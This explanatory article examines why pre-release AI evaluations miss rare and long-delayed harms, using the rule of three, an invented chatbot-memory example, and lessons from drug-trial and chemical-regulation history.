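# Evaluating AI capabilities before release for rare and long-delayed harms

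## The release decision and why ordinary testing misses some harms

Before a company releases an AI model, or adds a new capability to one that people already use, it runs tests called pre-release or pre-deployment evaluations to judge whether the system is safe enough. These tests work well on harms that are frequent and immediate. If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one medical question in fifty, a few hundred medical questions will almost certainly reveal the fault. But a test of ordinary size will probably not contain a single case of a very rare harm, and harms that take months or years of use to develop will appear only after the test is over. Drug regulators face the same difficulty and deal with it partly by requiring trials in successive phases. AI developers face it with very large audiences. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

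### The decision and who makes it

A capability is something an AI system can do that a company can decide to release separately, such as finding software flaws or remembering a user across sessions. A company can widen access in steps, so the decision is rarely a single yes or no. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A Japanese news report on that document, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes what changes at each stage. During research, the model runs in isolation. During internal deployment, staff use it for real work, and it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. During external deployment, outside individuals and organisations can use it. A safety review of the model and its safeguards comes before each move. Some capabilities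 never reach the general public. OpenAI offers its strongest tools for cyber defence and the life sciences only to professionals it has vetted.

A single capability can determine the conditions for releasing a model. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI concluded that its model Astra could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "Critical" class for cybersecurity, so OpenAI required stronger safeguards.

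The decision to release a model lies mainly with its developer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees leadership's decisions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal duties in California and the European Union, adds a rule about residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If that risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model until further measures reduce it. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, follows its own *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks.

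Outside groups have recently gained a role in this process. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company has begun to give a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, access similar to an employee's, and METR will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar role for METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. These groups supply evidence and conclusions, but the companies still decide whether to release a model.

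### What an evaluation measures

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of how prone a model is to cause or contribute to harm, and how severe the harm would be. The tester gives the model an input and checks whether the model does the right thing. The input may be an openly harmful request, or an innocent one with a high risk of unintended harm, such as a question about the right dose of a drug. When Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means the model scored better on a set of such tests.

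This kind of check assesses one reply to one input. It does not account for how many inputs the model will receive after release, or for what happens to a person over a year of replies that were each acceptable. OpenAI describes its pre-deployment evaluations as proxies for risk and treats a single round of attempts to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use. For many risks of harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, it expects monitoring after release to be more useful than evaluation before release.

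### An invented example and the terms it needs

Suppose a company wants to give its chatbot persistent memory, so that what a user says in one conversation carries over to later ones. The chatbot has 100 million weekly users who average five conversations each, for a total of 500 million conversations a week. Memory causes two harms that the company does not yet know about. Harm A is a dangerous reply, which occurs once in 10 million conversations. Harm B is a rise in serious mental-health crises, from 10 to 12 a year per 10,000 users, which begins only after about six months of use. These figures are invented.

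At full scale, Harm A comes to about 50 dangerous replies a week. Once most users have passed the six-month mark, Harm B comes to about 20,000 crises a year on top of the 100,000 that would happen anyway.

Epidemiologists and drug-safety specialists have terms for the features that matter here:

- *Exposure* is how much contact people have with the system, in conversations, users or time of use. The chatbot's exposure is 500 million conversations a week.
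- *Incidence* is the number of new cases of a harm per unit of exposure. The incidence of Harm A is one per 10 million conversations.
- *Latency* is the time between first exposure and the point at which someone can observe the harm. For Harm B it is about six months, and for Harm A it is close to nothing.
- *Detectability* is how likely it is that someone notices a harm, once it has happened, and records it as a harm. A dangerous reply stays in the conversation log, where a reviewer could find it, but the company may never hear of a crisis in a user's home.
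- *Attribution* means showing that a particular system caused a harm, in one case or across a population. Of every 12 crises among long-term users of the memory feature, ten would have happened without it, and the case notes may give no clue as to which ten.
- *Person-time* is the number of people exposed multiplied by how long each was exposed. A thousand people who use the chatbot for six months make 500 person-years.

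*Aspects to consider in causality assessment of safety signals*, a paper on drug safety, explains how to work out whether chance alone could account for a number of reported cases. The calculation needs the background incidence and the extent of exposure, and its form depends on whether exposure is counted in patients or patient-years. The paper also recommends repeating the calculation with the observed cases multiplied by up to ten, to allow for unreported cases. A correction that large gives some idea of how hard harms can be to detect, even in a field with long-standing reporting systems.

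### What a clean test proves

If a test produces no dangerous replies, the true rate may still be above zero, but the result limits how high it can plausibly be.

Call the probability of the harm in one trial p, and the number of independent trials n. The chance that one trial passes without the harm is 1 − p, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

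(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −2.996

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p. The left side becomes −np, and rounding 2.996 to 3 leaves

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials show no event, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no events would be less than about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

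With n = 100 the limit is 3% (exactly, 2.95%), so a hundred clean conversations cannot rule out a chatbot that fails one time in 34. With n = 1,000,000 the limit is three in a million. Across 500 million conversations a week, a chatbot failing at that rate would give 1,500 dangerous replies a week, thirty times the actual number for Harm A.

Drug-safety staff use the rule routinely. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of their methods, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975 and applies to subgroups as well as whole populations. The limit is higher for a subgroup because fewer tests cover it. If only 3,000 of the million test conversations involve teenagers, the limit for teenagers is one in a thousand. The review also warns that 3/n is an upper limit, and that reading it as an estimate may lead people to overstate how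 common an unobserved event is.

The derivation of the rule of three rests on assumptions that chatbot tests easily break. Ten thousand rewordings of one prompt are not ten thousand independent trials. Testers write many of their own prompts, and real users will type things that no tester thought of. The rule also counts an unnoticed harm as a success. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who assess medical evidence, raises two questions about any report of zero events: how thorough were the methods of detection, and how many patients did the researchers study and for how long? The rule of three helps only with the number of patients, not with the length of the study.

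### Too few trials

Harm A slips through for lack of numbers. If the company tests a million conversations, the chance that at least one contains the dangerous reply is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

If ten companies in the same position each ran this test carefully, about nine would find nothing. Those nine would then release the feature, and each would have 50 dangerous replies in the first full week. Even a well-made test can miss the problem because the public holds 500 times as many conversations every week as the test covers.

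Real evaluations often use far fewer than a million conversations. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* contrasts evaluations on thousands of examples with a deployed model that might process billions of queries a day. For example, a jailbreak, a technique for getting a model past its safeguards, may fail in several thousand test attempts but succeed once users have tried it a million times. If one success could be catastrophic, a clean test result gives little assurance that the model is safe to release.

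Running more trials helps detect a harm of this sort. A test of 10 million conversations would have a 63% chance of containing at least one case of Harm A, and forecasting methods can extract more information from a smaller sample. The obstacles are that large tests are expensive and that one bad reply is hard to recognise among millions, but more funding and better tools can help with both.

### Too little time

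Spending more money helps much less with Harm B. Suppose the company runs a four-week test. Memory will cause no extra crises during the test, whether it has 1,000 users or a million, because nobody will have used memory for six months.

Even if the company gave memory to all 100 million users for four weeks and detected every crisis, it would record about 7,700, the number expected from the background incidence. If it also had a comparison group without the feature, the rates in the two groups would match, and the company would conclude from a very large, properly controlled test that memory does no harm of this kind.

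Person-time can be a badly misleading measure of how well a study detects Harm B, which appears after six months of use. The four-week test adds up to 7.7 million person-years, none of them after the six-month mark. Ten thousand people who use the feature for a whole year add up to only 10,000 person-years, but about half of those fall after six months. Even this longer study is far too small, because it would contain about one extra crisis against roughly ten that would have happened anyway, and no analyst could distinguish that from chance. Detecting Harm B requires following many more people past the six-month mark.

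The background cases also make the rule of three hard to use, because it applies only when a study has zero events, and a study of Harm B will hardly ever meet that condition. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* is a study of a painkiller's possible effects on the liver, with a planned group of 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver trouble, the rule would have put the true rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the investigators expected 16 liver events in such a population, so they added a comparison group of about the same size. A company that worries about mental-health crises also needs a comparison group, and has to follow both groups long enough for the harm to appear.

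In the invented case, Harm B, which no four-week test can show, is also the more common harm, with 20,000 extra crises a year compared with about 2,600 dangerous replies. It fits poorly into the rules that developers now apply before release. OpenAI's governance framework is deliberately narrow because OpenAI wrote it with catastrophes in mind. It covers cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and its definition of severe harm includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. Harm B instead consists of separate crises in separate households, and most of those crises would have happened without the chatbot.

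## How drugs are reviewed in stages

As evidence of a drug's safety accumulates, regulators let more people take it, and for longer, and they keep studying it after it reaches the market. A company can win approval after giving a drug to only about 1,500 people, most of them for less than six months, even if millions will go on to take it for years.

### From animals to the market

A developer first tests a drug on animals. In the United States, it then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test the drug on people, submitting the animal results, trial plans and manufacturing details. The agency's reviewers have 30 days to let the trials begin or impose a "clinical hold", according to *Step 3*, an FDA guide to clinical research.

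Toxicologists can give animals doses far above the human dose, which makes a dose-related harm common enough to see in a small group. This works badly for harms that depend on something unusual about the individual patient. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guidance for companies, notes that drugs that cause severe liver injury in people have generally shown no clear liver toxicity in animals. Acetaminophen (paracetamol) is one of the few exceptions.

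Drugs are then tested in people in phases. The numbers and durations in the table come from the FDA, except the total at approval, which comes from an international guideline discussed below. The last column gives the rule-of-three limit for a trial with no cases of a given harm.

| Stage | People | Duration | Main question | Limit after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 20 to 100, often healthy volunteers | Several months | How much can the body tolerate, and what are the acute side effects? | About 14% to 3% |
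| Phase 2 | Up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | Does the drug look effective, and what are its side effects? | 1% (for 300 people) |
| Phase 3 | 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | Does it benefit a specific group of patients? | 1% to 0.1% |
| Approval | About 1,500 in all, for a long-term drug | No new trial | Do the benefits justify the risks? | 0.2% |
| Phase 4 | Several thousand patients | Varies | What else happens once the drug is on sale? | 0.06% (for 5,000 people) |

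These limits are optimistic because they are calculated as if everyone in the trial takes the drug. If half take a placebo, the limit doubles. Companies choose a trial's size mainly to show that the drug works, so the amount of safety evidence is largely a by-product.

By FDA's figures, about 70% of drugs move from phase 1 to phase 2, about 33% from phase 2 to phase 3, and 25 to 30% beyond phase 3. Together, these rates mean that six or seven of every 100 drugs that enter human trials get past phase 3. Many of the others fail because they do not work, so the failure rate is weaker evidence about safety than it might seem.

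### What 1,500 patients can exclude

The figure of 1,500 comes from ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), usually known as guideline E1. Regulators and drug companies in Europe, Japan and the United States use ICH to agree on common technical rules. E1 covers drugs that patients take for more than six months for non-life-threatening conditions. The European Medicines Agency's page *ICH E1 Population exposure* still lists the guideline as current.

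It contains three numbers, and the rule of three gives a limit for each:

- About 1,500 people should take the drug in all, including those who take it briefly. The limit after a clean result is 0.2%, or one in 500.
- Between 300 and 600 should take it for six months. A clean result here gives a limit of 1% to 0.5%, which fits ICH's stated aim of observing delayed events in the range of 0.5% to 5%.
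- At least 100 should take it for a year. The limit is 3%, a figure that ICH gives itself.

ICH does not expect trials before approval to characterise harms that affect fewer than one patient in 1,000. If 1,500 patients take a drug that injures one in 10,000, there is an 86% chance that none of them will be injured.

The case for following only 100 people for a whole year is that, with earlier drugs, most adverse events first appeared, and were most frequent, in the first few months. ICH called the information on this incomplete and described the choice of 100 as largely a matter of judgement. The argument is also somewhat circular, because if few trials run for longer than a year, regulators will see few late harms when they study the timing of harms.

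The United States and Japan wanted the twelve-month data before approval, while the European authorities would accept them afterwards. Japan sometimes accepted as few as 500 patients, because it required companies to monitor their drugs after approval. This approach explicitly accepts less evidence before release in exchange for more afterwards, which is a good trade only if the monitoring happens.

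E1 also lists reasons to run a larger or longer study. One is specific evidence that the drug might cause late harm, such as animal results or experience with a related drug. Another is that the drug has only a small benefit, or is given preventively to healthy people, only a fraction of whom will benefit. A third is concern that the drug might increase the rate of a harm that is already common in the population, in which case the company may need enough patients to detect an increase of a size chosen in advance.

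The invented chatbot with persistent memory shows how much these exceptions matter. If its developer followed only the general standard, 100 people would use memory for a year, giving 50 person-years of use after the first six months. Harm B's invented rate is two extra crises a year per 10,000 users, so the developer should expect 0.01 extra crises over those 50 person-years. The exception for harms with a high background rate would apply, but only if someone had already thought of mental-health crises as a possible effect of memory.

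### A trial large enough for a rare harm

Vaccine makers have occasionally run a trial big enough to look for a rare harm directly. The best-known example followed the failure of RotaShield, which the FDA licensed in August 1998 as the first rotavirus vaccine. Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in young children, and in the late 1990s it killed an estimated 600,000 of them a year.

There had been a faint warning in the earlier trials. *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, lists five cases of intussusception, a bowel obstruction in which one segment of bowel folds into another, among 10,054 vaccinated infants and one case among 4,633 infants in the control groups. The rate was more than twice as high with the vaccine, but six cases are too few to rule out chance. The vaccinated group made up 68% of the infants,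 so at least five of the six cases would fall in it about 39% of the time even if the vaccine had no effect.

The authorities listed the obstruction as a possible side effect and asked for monitoring. After 15 reports, CDC recommended a pause in July 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine that October. CDC's *Rotavirus Vaccine (RotaShield®) and Intussusception* puts the risk at one or two additional cases per 10,000 vaccinated infants. Only about 7,000 infants had received RotaShield itself before it was licensed, so its developers could have expected about one extra case. Even the five early cases may have been a coincidence, because they all followed a second or third dose, whereas later investigations found by far the largest increase in risk after the first.

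Merck was by then testing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, and had to show that it would not repeat the problem. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, explain how they arrived at the size of the trial. They assumed a background incidence of 50 cases per 100,000 infant-years and 102 days of risk per infant, spread over three doses. With 60,000 infants, half of them on placebo, a harmless vaccine would give

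60,000 × (102/365) × (50/100,000) ≈ 8 cases

Eight cases in 60,000 infants is still not much to work with, so the analysis looked at how the cases divided between the groups. If the vaccine multiplies the risk by R and the groups are equal in size, the chance that any one case belongs to the vaccine group is

π = R/(1 + R)

For a harmless vaccine, R is 1 and π is one half. An independent board learned which group each confirmed case belonged to as it came in. The board could recommend stopping the trial if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for R rose above 1. Six cases in a row from the vaccine group would have met that condition, since a harmless vaccine would produce such a run only once in 64 times. To pass at the end of the trial, the vaccine needed the upper end of the interval to be no more than 10. With eight cases, that meant at most four in the vaccine group. If the vaccine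 did not pass, Merck would add infants 10,000 at a time, up to 100,000.

The safety of the design depended on the stopping rule as well as the upper limit of 10, which sounds lax on its own. In Heyse and colleagues' simulations, a harmless vaccine passed 94% of the time and set off a false alarm the other 6%. A vaccine that multiplied the risk by six or more almost always stopped the trial, and one with RotaShield's pattern of risk had at least an 85% chance of stopping it.

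Merck needed to enroll one extra group of 10,000 infants in its rotavirus vaccine trial. Vesikari, Matson, Dennehy and colleagues (2006), in *Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine*, reported six cases of intussusception, a type of bowel obstruction, among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo within 42 days of any dose. The relative risk was 1.6 (confidence interval 0.4 to 6.4). A trial of a second vaccine, Rotarix, enrolled 63,225 infants and found six cases with vaccine and seven with placebo within 31 days of a dose.

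After both vaccines went on sale, researchers found a smaller risk. Yih, Lieu, Kulldorff and colleagues (2014), in *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants*, examined records covering 507,874 first doses of RotaTeq and found about 1.5 extra cases of intussusception per 100,000 infants. At that rate, Merck's trial would have contained about half an extra case. The CDC now puts the risk from rotavirus vaccination at between one in 20,000 and one in 100,000 US infants, and continues to recommend vaccination because of the protection it gives. The large trials ruled out a risk as large as RotaShield's, as their designers intended, but could not establish that the risk was zero.

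The circumstances of the study were favourable. Merck's investigators knew exactly which harm they were looking for, doctors could confirm it with a scan or in surgery, and it would probably appear within weeks. Staff contacted the parents on days 7, 14 and 42 after each dose, and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. Even so, the study took four years and more than 500 sites. According to Heyse and colleagues, the safety evidence for a new vaccine usually covers 5,000 to 10,000 people.

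### Measuring something more common instead

When a trial on that scale is impractical, investigators can look for a surrogate endpoint, an early and common measurement that stands in for a late or rare outcome. A good surrogate for harm can greatly reduce the number of patients a trial needs, because each participant gives some information even if nobody suffers the harm.

The QT interval is one such measurement. It is the time on an electrocardiogram from the start of the electrical signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract until they have reset. Some drugs delay this reset, which can set off torsade de pointes, a fast and irregular rhythm that can turn into ventricular fibrillation and cause sudden death. According to ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), companies very rarely record this arrhythmia in trials, even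 with drugs that have a significant tendency to cause it. But they can measure the QT interval in every volunteer.

ICH therefore recommends a dedicated study early in development, usually in healthy people. Some volunteers take the new drug, if possible at well above the intended dose, and others take a placebo. A third group usually receives a treatment known to lengthen the interval by about 5 milliseconds. If the investigators cannot detect that known effect, they have no reason to trust a finding that the new drug does not lengthen the interval. The same check is useful in any search for a harm that may not exist.

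The result is negative if the largest average lengthening is reliably below 10 milliseconds, which gives reasonable assurance that the true effect is no more than about 5. Drugs that lengthen the interval by 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause the arrhythmia, although ICH concedes that the added risk might be too small to detect. The danger is substantially higher above 20 milliseconds. The evidence for drugs between 5 and 20 milliseconds is inconclusive, and ICH calls the interval an "imperfect biomarker". A positive result leads to closer study of patients' hearts in later trials but does not by itself prove that the drug is dangerous.

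Hy's law, which takes its name from the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman, goes further and gives an estimate of the rate of the rare harm. Damaged liver cells leak enzymes called aminotransferases into the blood. A leak alone is a poor predictor, since tacrine raises these enzymes in up to half of patients and does not cause severe liver injury. Bilirubin, a waste product that the liver clears from the blood, is more informative. The liver has a large spare capacity for clearing it, so by the time bilirubin builds up, the damage is already extensive. FDA describes three conditions for a Hy's law case:

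1. The drug damages liver cells, which generally shows as more patients with enzymes at three or more times the upper limit of normal than in the control group.
2. One or more of the patients with raised enzymes also has bilirubin above twice the upper limit, without signs of a blocked bile duct.
3. Doctors can find no other explanation, such as viral hepatitis or another drug.

Roughly one in ten patients who meet these conditions dies or needs a liver transplant. Large studies in Spain and Sweden found about the same proportion. If 3,000 closely observed patients include no Hy's law case, the rate of such cases is probably below one in 1,000, so the rate of death or transplant is probably below one in 10,000. A company that counted only deaths and transplants would need 30,000 patients to establish the same limit.

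The method has a good record of spotting dangerous drugs. Trials of ximelagatran, an anti-clotting drug, produced at least 13 unexplained Hy's law cases among about 7,000 patients. That is roughly one in 500, which implies severe injury in about one in 5,000. The FDA knew of no drug that had Hy's law cases and later proved harmless to the liver in a larger population.

A clean result is less dependable, partly because the calculation assumes that patients take the drug for long enough. In short trials of ximelagatran after joint surgery, investigators saw no excess of raised liver enzymes, but in longer trials 7.6% of patients had them. Some drugs also injure the liver by another route, such as fialuridine, which disabled the cells' energy supply over months and caused only modest liver injury early on.

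A surrogate measure of benefit can hide a harm, as doctors learned from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have had a heart attack and have frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those heartbeats, and many doctors reasonably assumed that they would also prevent deaths. CAST's investigators first gave the drugs to each patient to check that they suppressed the extra beats, and only then assigned those who responded to stay on a drug or switch to a placebo.

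Echt, Liebson, Mitchell and colleagues reported in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991) that after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). The treatment had suppressed the extra beats, the surrogate measure, in every one of these patients. The extra beats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove it, and the drugs had a lethal effect of their own. Deaths are common after a heart attack, so a doctor treating patients one at a time would have had little chance of noticing the difference.

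### Harms that arrive late

Surrogates help only if somebody knows what the late harm will be. Nobody knew this for diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic oestrogen that doctors prescribed from the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1971, *Adenocarcinoma of the Vagina*, by Herbst, Ulfelder and Poskanzer, described eight young women in Boston with a cancer rarely seen at that age. The mothers of seven had taken the drug while pregnant with them, but none of the mothers of 32 comparison women had. Later that year the FDA warned doctors against prescribing it in pregnancy.

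Later estimates put the risk at about one in 1,000 exposed daughters, which is common enough for a large phase 3 trial to reveal. The problem was almost entirely the delay, because the cancers appeared roughly 15 to 20 years after exposure, and in the patients' children. In the early 1950s, researchers had run a controlled trial on about 1,600 pregnant women and found that the drug did not prevent miscarriage, but doctors kept prescribing it. If doctors had stopped because the drug didn't work, they would have prevented many of the cancers without knowing about the risk.

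Rofecoxib, a painkiller Merck sold as Vioxx, is closer to Harm B because it increased the rate of something common. FDA approved it in 1999. A year later, in a trial with about 8,000 patients, those on rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those on naproxen, an older painkiller. No group took a placebo, so the result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them. Merck favoured the second explanation. ICH had pointed out in 1995 that a comparison with another active drug does not directly measure the background rate.

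The answer came from a three-year trial that Merck was running to see whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. Bresalier, Sandler, Quan and colleagues, in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (2005), reported that 46 of 1,287 patients on the drug had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 of 1,299 on placebo. The rates were 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patient-years. Merck withdrew rofecoxib in September 2004.

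The paper first reported that the added risk became apparent only after 18 months. A correction published in 2006 withdrew that statement because the appropriate statistical test did not clearly support it. The harm's latency therefore remained uncertain even after a placebo-controlled trial had established that the harm was real. The trial found about 72 extra events a year per 10,000 patients, far more than the invented figure of two for Harm B.

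### Approval with conditions

Regulators can also approve a drug before the evidence is complete and attach conditions. Since 1992, the FDA has offered accelerated approval for drugs that treat serious conditions. The company has to show an effect on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit, and then confirm the benefit in a further trial. The second step matters because a drug can improve a surrogate and still harm patients, as CAST showed.

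The confirmatory trials required after accelerated approval often run late. *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns* (2022), a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that 104 of 278 accelerated approvals still had incomplete confirmatory trials. About a third of those 104 had at least one trial past its original completion date. Removing a drug can also take years. FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. Its confirmatory trial failed to show a benefit in 2019, but the drug stayed on the market until 2023.

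FDA can require other studies after approval, including studies of a suspected risk, and companies may agree to do others voluntarily. Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues followed 614 of these requirements and commitments from 2009 and 2010 in *The Fate of FDA Postapproval Studies* (2017). After five to six years, companies had completed just over half of the studies and had not started about a fifth. These delays are a serious weakness when a harm takes years to appear, because a study that starts five years late will report at least five years late, and patients take the drug in the meantime.

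Another kind of condition limits who can get the drug or how they use it. When FDA approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, it knew that the drug causes severe birth defects, so it required doctors, pharmacies and patients to register, and women who could become pregnant to take regular pregnancy tests.

A warning on the label is much weaker, as the painkiller bromfenac showed. Two of the 1,195 patients in its trials had raised liver enzymes and raised bilirubin, and the liver problems appeared in long-term use. The FDA approved it in July 1997 for short-term use only and recommended a maximum of ten days, but doctors prescribed it for longer to patients with arthritis. Reports of liver failure arrived within six months and continued despite stronger warnings, and the drug left the market in June 1998. All the patients with severe cases had taken it for more than ten days.

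Monitoring advice was no more effective for troglitazone, a diabetes drug. In four letters, FDA and the manufacturer urged doctors to test patients' livers every month, but many did not do so regularly. Even if every doctor had complied, the tests would have given only partial protection. In 19 of 94 cases of liver failure that FDA analysed, the patient went from normal test results to irreversible injury in less than a month.

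In both cases the trials had produced a usable warning before approval, but harm followed because the conditions did not control what doctors did. In December 2022 Congress passed a law that lets FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The law also gives FDA a faster procedure for withdrawing a drug if the company does not carry out the trial with due diligence.

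## How chemicals are reviewed when harm may take decades

Chemical regulators have less evidence than drug regulators. Toxicologists cannot ethically give volunteers an industrial solvent for a year to see whether it causes cancer, so most of the evidence about people comes from workers exposed to such chemicals on the job. Doses are also harder to determine, because people take in chemicals from dust, water and furniture, often without knowing it, and no doctor records the amounts. A patient accepts a drug's risks in return for treatment, but someone who drinks the water downstream of a factory usually gets no benefit from the exposure, so regulators look for an exposure level they expect to harm almost nobody.

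### From an animal dose to a human limit

Risk assessors work in four steps: hazard identification, dose-response assessment, exposure assessment and a comparison of the results. The sweetener aspartame is a convenient example because its figures are simple, although people choose to consume it, which isn't true of many chemicals.

In hazard identification, toxicologists work out what kinds of harm a substance can cause at any dose. In 2023 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classed aspartame as "possibly carcinogenic", on limited evidence. That classification doesn't indicate how much aspartame would be dangerous.

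For the dose-response assessment, toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and look for the highest dose without a visible harmful effect. In long-term rat studies of aspartame this no-effect dose was 4,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Assessors divide it by ten in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by ten again in case some people are more sensitive than the average person:

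4,000 / (10 × 10) = 40 mg per kg a day

European regulators and the World Health Organization's experts use this limit. For an adult of 70 kg it comes to 2,800 mg a day.

Next, assessors estimate exposure. A can of diet drink contains up to about 300 mg of aspartame, so three cans a day would give the same adult about 13 mg per kg. Finally, assessors divide the no-effect dose by the exposure to get the margin of safety, which here is about 310, well above the customary 100. For an industrial chemical, estimating exposure is often the weakest of the four steps, because assessors have to rely on models of factory emissions and product use.

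The two tenfold factors are a convention. Two FDA scientists, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh, proposed a hundredfold margin in 1954, and later data reasonably support it for many substances. Assessors add further factors when a study was short or when even the lowest dose tested did harm.

A "no-effect" dose may still have effects that the study was too small to detect. If none of 50 animals shows an effect, the true rate at that dose could still be almost 6%, and with ten animals it could be 26%. Small studies therefore tend to give higher no-effect doses and looser limits, which gives companies an incentive to test fewer animals. Many assessors now prefer a benchmark dose. They fit a curve to all the dose groups, estimate the dose that would harm, say, an extra 10% of animals, and use the lower end of the confidence interval as the starting point for the limit. Smaller studies produce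 wider intervals, so under this method they lead to stricter limits.

These reviews deal with one chemical at a time, but several chemicals can each stay within their own limits and together exceed a safe total. A group of chemists has therefore proposed adding a "mixture allocation factor" to EU rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026).

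### The two-year rodent study

The standard animal test for cancer lasts two years, which is most of a rat's life, so toxicologists can observe effects that can take decades to appear in people. They usually give each of three doses to about 50 males and 50 females and keep a control group of the same size, which makes about 400 animals per species. The top dose is roughly the most the animals can tolerate without dying early of something other than cancer.

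Toxicologists use high doses to make up for the small number of animals. Suppose a chemical causes cancer in one person in 100,000 at everyday doses, and rats are equally sensitive. A group of 50 rats on the everyday dose would develop an average of 0.0005 extra tumours. Even if no control animal develops a tumour, about five of the 50 dosed rats must develop one before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (a probability of about 3%). If risk rises in proportion to dose, a dose 10,000 times higher will cause cancer in one rat in ten, giving a 57% chance of seeing at least five tumours in a group of 50.

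Assessors then have to get back down to the everyday dose. For chemicals that cause cancer by damaging DNA, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) normally assumes a straight line between the lowest well-measured effect and zero. If a dose D gives cancer to an extra 10% of animals, the estimated risk at a lower dose d is

risk = 10% × d/D

Nobody can check this line directly at a risk of one in 100,000, and it can overestimate or underestimate the risk. It overestimates the risk from saccharin, which caused bladder tumours in male rats when it made up about 5% of their diet. The saccharin formed a deposit in the rats' urine that injured the bladder, which doesn't happen in people who use it as a sweetener. The US government took saccharin off its list of suspected carcinogens in 2000. For vinyl chloride, the raw material of PVC plastic, a line drawn from the highest doses underestimates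 the risk at low ones. Vinyl chloride becomes dangerous only after liver enzymes convert it, and high doses overwhelm those enzymes, so the number of tumours levels off.

In the 1970s the US National Center for Toxicological Research used about 24,000 mice to try to determine the shape of the dose-response curve for a known carcinogen, down to a risk of about 1%. Liver tumours increased roughly in proportion to the dose, while bladder tumours stayed rare until the dose was high and then increased steeply. If one chemical can produce two different curves in one strain of mouse, no general rule for extrapolation is safe to apply without knowing how the chemical causes harm.

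### Europe: evidence by the tonne

The EU's main chemicals law, REACH, requires more evidence from companies that make or import more of a chemical each year. It groups these quantities into bands, and each band includes the requirements of the bands below it.

| Tonnes a year | Main health evidence added |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | Skin and eye irritation, allergy, short-term poisoning, mutations in bacteria |
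| 10 or more | A 28-day animal study, a first screen for effects on reproduction, further tests for genetic damage |
| 100 or more | A 90-day animal study, a study of effects on the unborn |
| 1,000 or more | Fuller reproductive studies and, under certain conditions, a two-year cancer study |

Tonnage is a practical substitute for exposure because a company knows how much it sells but rarely how much people inhale. But it is crude, since ten companies that each sell nine tonnes all stay in the lowest band even though 90 tonnes reach the market. A substance that never breaks down also accumulates, so nine tonnes a year for 30 years can leave 270 tonnes in the environment.

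The upper bands are also less strict than they appear in the table. According to reachonline.eu's *Annex X*, a company that reaches 1,000 tonnes must submit a proposal and a timetable for the additional evidence, so it can sell large quantities before the longest studies are finished, as a drug company can under accelerated approval. The cancer study is needed only if the chemical is widely used or exposure is long-term, and there is also a warning sign, such as precancerous changes in a shorter study. Registration does not amount to approval, because the European Chemicals Agency checks that each file is complete but examines the quality of only some, usually after sales have begun.

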